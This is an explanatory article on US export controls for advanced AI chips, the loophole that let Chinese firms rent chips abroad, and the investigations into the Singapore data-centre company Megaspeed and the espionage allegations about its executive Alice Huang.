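# The Megaspeed scandal, Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia and the US rule on remote access to AI chips

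## US chip export controls and the renting of computing power abroad

Jensen Huang, co-founder of the American chip designer Nvidia, resigned as its chief executive on 12 November 2026. Two weeks earlier, news reports had said that US intelligence regarded Alice Huang, an executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, as a Chinese intelligence asset. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced AI chips in overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November.

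Chinese companies had needed a US licence to buy such chips since October 2022. They did not need one to rent the chips in a third country, because American law did not count renting as an export.

### Export licences and BIS

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. Most goods leave the United States without one, but the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) require licences for some exports, chiefly goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the EAR, decides licence applications and pursues violators. In July 2025, for example, the American company Cadence pleaded guilty and paid about $213 million over sales of chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export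 Controls and China* (2025).

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and how the recipient will use it. A requirement based on the intended use is called an end-use control. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people it considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them even with items that other buyers in the same country could get without one. When BIS creates a licence requirement, it usually announces whether applications will face a "presumption of approval", which makes the licence close to a formality, a "presumption of denial", which is close to a ban, or some other standard of review.

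The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) sets out. A Singaporean firm therefore needs a US licence to resell a controlled chip to a buyer in Beijing, even if no American takes part in the sale. Sending the chip without a licence is diversion, which means moving controlled goods to a buyer or country other than the one declared or permitted.

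### Why the United States restricted AI chips

According to the Congressional Research Service, American firms could sell China a wide range of semiconductor products before 2018. The first Trump administration tightened the rules mostly company by company, mainly targeting the telecoms manufacturer Huawei. On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration went further and restricted a class of technology for all of China. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls on the grounds that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military planning and decisions, and to monitor its own citizens.

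A year later, BIS argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that companies use advanced chips to train AI models, which can improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. So from early on, the agency was concerned as much with what people could make using the chips as with the chips themselves. It did not limit the restriction to military buyers. The Congressional Research Service points to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on commercial advances in semiconductors and AI. A control covering only military buyers would therefore miss commercial laboratories whose work may end up with the military.

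Nvidia, the company with most at stake, redesigned its products to fit the rules. The October 2022 controls covered its A100 and H100 chips. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with the speed of the link between chips cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 BIS extended the controls to these versions, partly by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 500 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 8,000, regardless of the speed of its link to other chips. Nvidia then made a weaker chip, the H20. The second Trump administration first required a licence for the H20 and then, in August 2025, approved its sale to China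 on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

### Country Group D:5 and the headquarters test

The 2023 rule also changed which buyers the controls covered, and two terms from it recur throughout the Megaspeed affair.

Country Group D:5, a column in a table of countries attached to the EAR, lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, the State Department's embargo list prevails wherever the two differ, so BIS does not choose the members itself. Macau is not in the group, so the regulations often use the phrase "Country Group D:5 or Macau". Hong Kong counts as part of China.

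The October 2022 chip controls at first applied to China and Macau. From 17 November 2023, BIS extended them to all of Country Group D:5, with a presumption of denial for licence applications, and to other countries, such as Vietnam and Saudi Arabia, with a presumption of approval for most buyers. Singapore and Malaysia were in neither group, so a seller could ship Nvidia's best chips to an ordinary company in either country without a US export licence.

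The one important exception is the headquarters test. A seller needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, regardless of where the buyer is located. The Malaysian subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese under the test. Without it, any Chinese firm could have opened an office in Kuala Lumpur and ordered chips from there.

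### How renting escaped the controls

A company in Shanghai that wanted to train a large AI model on several thousand of Nvidia's most advanced chips would need a licence to buy them, and BIS would probably refuse it. The company's foreign subsidiaries would face the same restriction because of the headquarters test.

Now a Singaporean company with Singaporean owners places the order. It is not on the Entity List and Singapore is not a restricted destination, so under the 2023 rules the seller needs no licence. The Singaporean company installs the chips in a data centre in Malaysia, which does not require a licence either. It then signs a contract with the company in Shanghai, whose engineers log in over the internet, upload their code and training data, run the chips for three months and download the finished model.

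The company in Shanghai has the computing power it wanted, although no chip has gone to China or been diverted. Unlike an owner, it cannot resell the hardware or take it apart, and the provider can cut off its access, but these limits matter little once a model has been trained. BIS calls using chips over a network without possessing them "remote access", and Megaspeed's line of business was renting out computing power from data centres.

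The legal basis for treating such rentals as outside the controls was a January 2009 letter from BIS. A company, whose name BIS withheld, had asked the agency in October 2008 how the EAR applied to grid and cloud computing, then fairly new services in which customers ran programs on other people's machines. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was a service and not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS concluded from this that the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, and that it was not the exporter of a computation's results merely because a customer sent them abroad.

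If the provider also sent controlled software or technical manuals to the customer, BIS still treated that as an export. An American provider also still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile projects, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, but a provider that could not see what its customers were running, like the one in the letter, would seldom have had such knowledge.

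The advisory opinion was a weak basis for an industry to rely on. BIS issued it to a single applicant, on facts the applicant had described, and warned that other facts might lead to other obligations. It concerned a network of loosely connected computers shared by many customers, which is quite different from a hall of AI chips rented to one client. But BIS applied the same reasoning in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which found that no software is exported when foreign customers use it on an American server without downloading it. Cloud companies built their compliance systems on this understanding for nearly twenty years, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), which describes a bill that would change it by statute.

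In May 2023, seven months after the first chip controls, the Washington think tank CNAS pointed out in *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* that the controls did not stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through cloud providers. CNAS expected the practice to become common if export restrictions widened the performance gap between chips available in China and those available abroad.

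### The AI Diffusion Rule and what replaced it

The Biden administration made the first broad attempt to deal with the problem in its last days. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued on 15 January 2025, would have required licences for advanced AI chips almost everywhere and sorted the world into three tiers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States and 18 partner countries were exempt; China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial; and data centres in most other countries could obtain chips through a programme of advance approval, subject to caps on the total computing power each company could place in each country. The rule also aimed to restrict Chinese access to computing power through third parties, including cloud services.

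Singapore and Malaysia were both in the middle tier, so the Singaporean company in the example above would have had to deal with BIS before receiving a large shipment. BIS could then have asked who the tenants would be.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 12 May, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, as the law firm Wiley reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance* (2025). Industry and allied governments had protested against it. BIS stopped enforcing the rule, but the text stayed in the EAR for another eighteen months.

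The day after the announcement, BIS (2025) published a policy statement on the training of AI models for Chinese customers, its most direct statement on rented computing power before November 2026. Under the policy, a licence might be needed to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, or to transfer chips already abroad for the same purpose. Americans might also need a licence to support such training in any way.

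The conditions greatly narrow this requirement, which would otherwise seem to cover the Shanghai company's contract. A licence was necessary only if the supplier had "knowledge" that the model itself would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Knowing that the customer was Chinese, or that it meant to train a very capable model, was not enough. A Chinese internet company training a general-purpose chatbot in Malaysia fell outside the requirement unless there were signs of a military or intelligence user behind it. The statement also dealt only with training and did not mention running finished models, which takes a great deal of computing power too.

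The statement's legal weight was also modest. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) says it conveyed BIS's "enforcement posture". Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* likewise notes that the May documents were not regulations, though they raised the standard of checking that BIS expected from industry. BIS also warned that it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such military uses on behalf of Chinese parties, even if the companies had broken no rule. A listing could ruin a data centre operator that depends on American chips, so the statement probably had some deterrent effect beyond its legal force.

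The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips from its original place in the EAR into a new worldwide licence requirement. BIS later stopped enforcing that requirement without formally repealing the rule, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the headquarters test still applied. If it didn't, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia could buy the chips outright and would have no need to rent.

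BIS took a little over a year to settle the point publicly. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the headquarters test had applied since November 2023 and still did. It added that bona fide data centre operators who otherwise complied with the EAR could keep using the chips they had "until further notice".

The guidance clarified who could buy chips but did not change the rules on renting them. By then BIS had begun to ask about customers renting computing power, but only when the seller already needed a licence. In January, BIS (2026) published a rule that allowed case-by-case approval for certain advanced chips and required applicants to list any remote users who were located in China or several other countries, or who had an ultimate parent there. A seller supplying chips to a Singaporean company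 for a data centre in Malaysia did not have to apply for a licence, so it did not have to list remote users.

Just before the November rule, the usual reading of US export controls was that they did not bar data centres from giving remote access to customers in countries to which the chips themselves could not go without a licence, as Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. BIS may not fully accept that reading of the earlier controls. The new rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), calls its control on data centres "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely.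 Operators who relied on the 2009 letter have a stake in whether those assertions hold.

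## How Megaspeed bought Nvidia chips and what it is suspected of

Megaspeed International was one of the operators whose business depended on the usual reading of the rules. It bought servers containing Nvidia chips, put them in data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia, and rented out the computing power. Its best-known customer is the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

News reports often merge three suspicions about Megaspeed: that it moved chips to China, hid Chinese ownership or control from its suppliers, and rented computing power to Chinese companies. The evidence is by far the strongest for the renting, which was generally legal until 19 November 2026. Moving the chips to China without a licence was illegal throughout, and no public evidence proves that Megaspeed did it.

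### From gaming subsidiary to Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia

Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road Holdings, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road spun it off five months after the chip controls of October 2022, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The buyer was Huang Le Ltd, a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le. She is not related to Jensen Huang.

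Accounts of 7Road's ties to the Chinese state differ. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary about a New York Times investigation, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) called 7Road a "Chinese government-owned cloud company". APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* describes it as a gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors, which could mean much less than state ownership.

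In November 2023, Huang's company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, who is now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner. Megaspeed had only $5.7 million in cash at the end of that year, yet by late 2025 it was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) cites Singapore records that list the company's assets as $75 in 2022 and nearly $3 billion in 2024. A subsidiary that does no business can easily have assets of $75, but the $3 billion needs explaining.

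Alibaba may be a large part of the explanation for how Megaspeed could order so many servers with so little cash. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reported a financing link between the two companies. Reuters later reviewed Megaspeed's internal records and found billions of dollars in refundable deposits involving Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, according to *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026). A big customer paying in advance would provide the cash for the orders, and might also gain a good deal of influence over a supplier it did not own.

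Tan has been hard to find. In October 2025, Cheong and Lim traced the address of a company he owns to a co-working space in Singapore, where a receptionist had no record of the company (*The Megaspeed Mystery*, 2025). According to Cotton's letter, he is in Shanghai.

Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, Cheong and Liang report. One of them, Speedmatrix, operated facilities in Malaysia and Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Megaspeed rented at least some of its space from a data centre business owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, until the business removed it as a tenant.

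### The route from Nvidia to the customer

Nvidia sells few of its data centre chips directly to the companies that run them. It relies on distributors, cloud providers and firms that build the chips into complete servers, as Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains. A chip is much harder to trace once it is inside a server.

Megaspeed's hardware came from Aivres Systems in California, according to APH Networks. Cotton's letter likewise describes chips passing through a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker under US sanctions. Buying from such a subsidiary was not in itself a violation. Until September 2025, the Entity List covered only companies that BIS had specifically named, not their subsidiaries, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). BIS then extended the list to majority-owned affiliates, but later suspended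 the change.

The machines went from the server maker to Southeast Asia. According to *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026), the companies under investigation there, including Megaspeed, bought physical servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without the servers entering the Singapore market. The servers should then have gone to a data centre, where Megaspeed would install and connect them and a customer such as Alibaba would use them over a network.

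If Megaspeed was, as it said, a Singaporean company buying for its own data centres, nobody along this route needed a US licence. The suppliers' legal position therefore depended largely on who controlled Megaspeed and where the servers went after they reached Malaysia, neither of which the suppliers could easily check from California.

### How many chips Megaspeed bought

Published totals range from $2 billion to $13.3 billion. According to Cotton's summary, the New York Times investigation put Megaspeed's purchases at nearly 2% of Nvidia's worldwide data centre sales in the previous year. APH Networks puts the commitment at $2 billion. Bloomberg's figure, published two months later, was more than twice that.

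In November 2026, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* linked the relationship between the two Huangs to the shipment of at least $7.5 billion in chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* puts the number of chips at 240,000. The largest figure, $13 billion, comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed, which cover 110 contracts, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026).

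| Total | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | APH Networks, on a commitment made by 2024 | Chips Megaspeed undertook to buy over the next year |
| At least $4.6 billion, about 136,000 chips | Bloomberg, December 2025, in Thairath Online | Imports into Malaysia and Indonesia from 2023 to November 2025, from customs data |
| At least $7.5 billion, 240,000 chips | The Information, November 2026, with the chip count from Tom's Hardware | Shipments attributed to Alice Huang's relationship with Jensen Huang |
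| $13.3 billion | Reuters, December 2026, in The Straits Times | Contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025 |

The Reuters total includes refundable deposits, loans and about $300 million in agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, so it is not the amount Megaspeed spent on chips. A single batch of servers could also appear in it several times, as a deposit, a purchase and a rental contract. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) gives the same total in Singapore dollars.

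The Information's larger dollar total mostly reflects more chips, since it works out to about $31,000 a chip, compared with $34,000 for Bloomberg's. Bloomberg found that over half of its 136,000 chips were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, whereas Tom's Hardware describes The Information's 240,000 as mostly older H100s and H200s. Both can be right if at least half of the additional 104,000 chips were older models. The Information may also have counted chips that Alice Huang helped other companies obtain, since its total is tied to her and not to Megaspeed's customs records.

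None of these figures is a count of chips found in China. The Information's headline refers to "chip sales to China", which could include chips that Chinese companies used in Malaysia. The Tom's Hardware headline makes the much stronger claim that the chips moved "into China".

### Chips moved to China

The main evidence for diversion is Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed's imports did not match the data centres the news agency could identify. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the reporting suggests that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres held tens of thousands fewer chips than the company had imported.

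US officials from BIS had already inspected Megaspeed's Malaysian site in late 2024 and found servers that should have been running still sealed in shipping crates, according to a New York Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. Visitors to the company's offices in Singapore and Malaysia found them nearly empty.

The crates could mean that Megaspeed was about to send the servers elsewhere, or that it had bought hardware faster than it could find space and electricity for it. They also show that those servers were still in Malaysia on the day of the inspection.

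Stockpiling is another possible innocent explanation. Megaspeed made most of the purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which summarises Bloomberg. That was the deadline for complying with the AI Diffusion Rule and its licensing system. A legitimate operator had good reason to stock up before the deadline, and would then have owned many more chips than its data centres could hold, but a smuggler would have had the same reason to hurry. Stockpiling also becomes a weaker explanation with time, and Bloomberg was still finding a gap seven months later.

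On 28 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (*Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). This is the most direct report of restricted chips at a site in China connected to her. To prove that Megaspeed diverted the chips, investigators would still have to match them to servers the company had bought.

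Some Nvidia chips are smuggled to China through Malaysia. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, less than 0.3% of Megaspeed's reported imports, although C4ADS warns that its findings "almost certainly understate" how many chips were diverted. It discusses Megaspeed separately from these shipments, as a case of opaque ownership.

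Sending these chips from Malaysia to China had required a US licence since October 2022. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications for the H200 case by case, but a licence was still required, and the change did not cover Blackwells.

### Chinese ownership or control hidden from suppliers

Megaspeed's ownership matters because of the headquarters test, which applied from 17 November 2023. If Megaspeed counted as Chinese, its suppliers needed a licence even for chips that never left Malaysia.

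Tan's company bought Megaspeed that same month. The sale may have been meant to give the company a Singaporean owner on paper just as Chinese ownership became a problem. Or it may have been genuine, since the new rule gave any owner with Chinese ties a good reason to sell.

Singapore's inquiry provides the best public evidence that the formal ownership records are incomplete. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that Alice Huang was director and managing director from March to November 2023, the month of the sale. But the Ministry of Home Affairs, explaining an investigation that began in February 2025, calls her the "then-CEO", chairperson and one of the key controllers of Megaspeed. The police also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. If the Singapore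 authorities are right, she still had considerable power over Megaspeed after formally selling it.

That does not settle whether Megaspeed was Chinese under US law. The headquarters test depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are based, and it is hard to apply when the controller is an individual. Huang is a resident of Hong Kong, which counts as part of China under the EAR. According to Cotton's letter, most of Megaspeed's executives were based in China, so BIS could argue that the company's real headquarters was there too. C4ADS says only that Megaspeed's ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia said in December 2025 that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders.

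If Megaspeed was headquartered in China, selling it restricted chips without a licence was illegal. Megaspeed made most of its purchases before May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule and left doubt about the headquarters test. Some exporters might cite that doubt in their defence, but it would not help much with sales to Megaspeed. The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) describes it as an "opening" for sales to Chinese companies abroad. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) argues that American firms had probably made such sales illicitly.

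Lying to a supplier can also be a crime in Singapore, regardless of US export law. Between February 2025 and July 2026, prosecutors there charged four people and four companies with offences including fraud by false representation over server purchases. The companies, which do not include Megaspeed, are three firms in the Aperia group and Luxuriate Your Life, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four individuals face additional charges and four companies face charges* (2026).

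### Computing power rented to Chinese companies

Few dispute that Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba. Bloomberg named Alibaba as a customer in December 2025, and Nvidia responded that the export rules allowed Megaspeed's cloud services. Reuters found agreements with Apex for computing capacity that run through 2028. According to a later headline in The Information, Nvidia introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang as a "workaround" for the export controls. The headline appears beside The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Right-Hand Man Oversaw Chip Customers*.

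Even if Nvidia did arrange the introduction, that would not make a lawful workaround illegal. Suppliers were generally free to rent out computing power. The main exception was for those who knew it would be used for weapons of mass destruction or Chinese military intelligence.

The New York Times reported that Megaspeed ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, which co-founded a laboratory with ties to China's armed forces, according to *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alibaba called the report "groundless". This possible military connection explains why US officials would worry about the rentals, but the exception required knowledge of what the computing power was for. Evidence that the laboratory used Megaspeed's chips, and that Megaspeed or its suppliers knew it, would matter far more.

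The Reuters records raise a harder legal question, whether Apex rented servers or acquired them, because they include agreements with Apex for Blackwell-based systems as well as for computing capacity. If Apex only paid for access to systems that belonged to Megaspeed, it was renting. If any of the agreements transferred the servers themselves to Apex, the transfer would have required a licence even within Malaysia, because Apex's parent is Chinese and the headquarters test would have applied. Large deposits alone do not show which happened. The answer depends on who held title to the machines, who possessed them and who could decide where they went.

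### Nvidia's checks and Megaspeed's answers

Nvidia defended its customer throughout 2025. In December it told Bloomberg that it had inspected Megaspeed's data centres several times, that all the chips were there, and that its internal inquiries had found no diversion.

By then, Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed six months earlier. It put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, a month after US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed this in November 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Cotton's letter, written before the disclosure, says Megaspeed stopped ordering in the summer of 2025 as officials in Malaysia and Singapore cracked down on smuggling.

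When Nvidia vouched for Megaspeed in December, the public did not know that Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. This makes Nvidia's public assurances look incomplete, though stopping sales to a customer under investigation is prudent and does not prove that Nvidia thought Megaspeed was guilty.

Nvidia's inspections are also limited because they show only what is in a building on a particular day. Tom's Hardware describes other smuggling cases in which people took chips out of servers after an inspection, and an accusation that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres to pass audits before shipping the chips onward. To trust Nvidia's conclusion, an outsider would want to know the dates of the visits, the number of chips counted and whether inspectors matched them to sales records.

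Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. In December 2025 it told Bloomberg that it complied with all relevant laws, including US export controls, and referred further questions to Nvidia, which by then was no longer willing to sell to it.

Megaspeed changed its approach as the scandal grew. On 12 November 2026, Tan announced that a US law firm would conduct a "comprehensive census" of the company's chips and check its compliance with export controls, as The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports. Megaspeed also said it had cooperated with US inspections, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A credible census could largely settle whether chips are missing, but it would reveal much less about who controlled the company.

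### The investigations

The US investigation began in 2024, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), so it was already under way when Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate in October 2025. That December, people familiar with the inquiry told reporters that it had not established any violations, according to DigiTimes.

The Commerce Department later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed was known to face charges as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Within a week, the two departments confirmed that the Justice Department was leading a criminal export control investigation, as Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports. In the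 US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), they said that they do not normally comment on open cases but wanted to correct "inaccurate information".

Singapore has been running its own investigation since February 2025. It does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, so its police are examining whether companies lied in Singapore about their server purchases and whether servers declared for Malaysia went elsewhere. The police were not investigating Huang for espionage, the allegation that later made her famous.

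On 24 June 2025, BIS carried out a voluntary check at Megaspeed in Singapore with Huang present. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it first learned of the US interest in Megaspeed and Huang through this check. Singapore police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport.

In February 2026, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence to establish that Huang had committed offences relating to the declarations. They gave her a stern warning over the inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. The finding covers only Singaporean offences, and the police reached it with limited help from abroad. They had asked for information relating to Supermicro, an American server maker, which provided "limited cooperation". Singapore raised the matter with US authorities in July 2025 and has repeatedly asked the Justice Department and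 the FBI for help since September 2025, with little result.

In a separate indictment, the Justice Department accuses several Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China through another company, according to Epoch AI. Malaysian prosecutors have also charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed is not charged in either case. As of December 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry saw no clear evidence that Megaspeed had broken the rules there.

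Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

He was speaking the day after BIS moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, along with Apex, Speedmatrix and four other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to the EAR, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say any diversion had occurred. BIS and other agencies can list a company based on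 an administrative judgement about risk, without proving an offence in court. The listing probably had little effect on Megaspeed's supply of new Nvidia chips, since Nvidia had stopped selling to the company 17 months earlier.

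## What US officials allege about Alice Huang and what is disputed

Unnamed US officials have alleged that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. They described classified intelligence to journalists, mainly at The New York Times, but the evidence is not public. The allegation is separate from the suspicion that Megaspeed diverted chips from Malaysia, and either could be true without the other.

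### What The New York Times reported

The first report, published in a newspaper on 29 October 2026, said American officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset who was "funneling information to Beijing", according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Nvidia Chief Is Seen as Target of Chinese Spy Plot* (2026). She was already under scrutiny over chips that might be going to China, and surveillance of her revealed that she had become close to Jensen Huang. The newspaper's headline presented him as the target of the plot.

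Surveillance can show fairly directly who someone is close to. Officials would need evidence of what Alice Huang told people and who they were to show that she passed information to Beijing, and evidence of what her contacts wanted from her to show that Beijing was using her to reach Jensen Huang. The US government has published neither kind of evidence.

The second report, on 6 November, named the agency, calling her "a spy for China's Ministry of State Security" (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. Slashdot's *China's Top Spy Agency Recruited Woman Who Targeted Jensen Huang* (2026) quotes the passage. According to Moon's *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO* (2026), the report said that the MSS had recruited her, and US officials said that Jensen Huang was romantically involved with her.

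On 8 December the Times extended the allegation to other people at Megaspeed, reporting that multiple executives had "maintained contact with China's premier spy agency" (quoted in Political Wire, *Megaspeed Had Multiple Contacts with China’s Spy Agency*, 2026). *U.S. Intelligence Links Multiple Nvidia Customer Executives to China’s Spy Agency* (The Intellectualist, 2026) attributes the claim to officials with direct knowledge of US intelligence reports. The officials said that some of these current and former employees may have been assets, but they did not name the executives or disclose what the contacts were about.

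The December claim is weaker than the earlier ones. The officials said only that some of the executives "may" have had contact with the MSS, which is not the same as working for it. If the claim is right, though, the MSS was interested in the company as well as in one woman's relationship with Nvidia's chief executive.

### How far others have confirmed the allegation

The relationship is well supported. Jensen Huang admitted an affair to Nvidia's staff in early November, without naming the woman, and Taiwanese television had filmed him talking to Alice Huang in a Taipei restaurant in May 2025. The Associated Press article *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) later referred to his admission of an affair with a suspected Chinese spy.

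An Axios report gives some separate support to the claim that US agencies were watching Alice Huang. Citing several anonymous sources, Axios reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had received a classified memo based on surveillance of her and an inquiry into Megaspeed, according to *What did Trump admin know about Nvidia spy claims?* (Cameron, 2026). But Axios's sources may have been the same people who spoke to the Times, or people who had read the same intelligence. A memo about her also shows that officials were worried but doesn't prove that their concerns were correct.

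No news organisation is known to have independently confirmed that the MSS recruited her. On 16 November NPR said in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (NPR, 2026) that it had "not independently verified the claims". Many of the other articles about the allegation summarise the Times, so they add little evidence.

*HSBC Résumé Check Drew Western Intelligence Interest to Alice Huang* (2026), published by the smaller outlet Asian Value Investor, cites six people on how she first attracted attention. They said an investigator at HSBC's private bank in Hong Kong found several versions of her name and could not verify her earlier employment. The investigator contacted a former colleague from MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, who asked Taiwan for help. The Times instead reported that Taiwan began monitoring her in 2024 after guidance from the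 US government, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Links Deepen Scrutiny of Alice Huang* (2026).

The two accounts may describe different stages of the same process. Neither provides much evidence about whether she was a spy. People who do business in both Chinese and English often use more than one name, and a bank may fail to verify an old job for ordinary reasons. Asian Value Investor itself calls the recruitment allegation unproven.

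US officials speaking on the record have been more cautious than the anonymous ones. On 12 November Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese spy (Reuters, *US Justice Department has not concluded Alice Huang was Chinese spy*, 2026). This does not necessarily contradict the Times. Intelligence agencies can base a judgement on intercepted messages and secret sources that prosecutors could not use in court, while the Justice Department has to consider what it could prove to a jury.

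Asked about Alice Huang, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that any Chinese national must "share information with Chinese intelligence services", according to *Alice Huang under DOJ foreign-agent investigation, CBS reports* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would apply to every Chinese citizen, so he neither confirmed nor denied anything about her in particular.

### What "asset" can mean

Intelligence officials use "asset" for people with very different ties to a spy agency. *What Kind of 'Asset' Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* (Tatlow, 2026) reports three possibilities set out by Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst who now heads the Jamestown Foundation, a US research institute.

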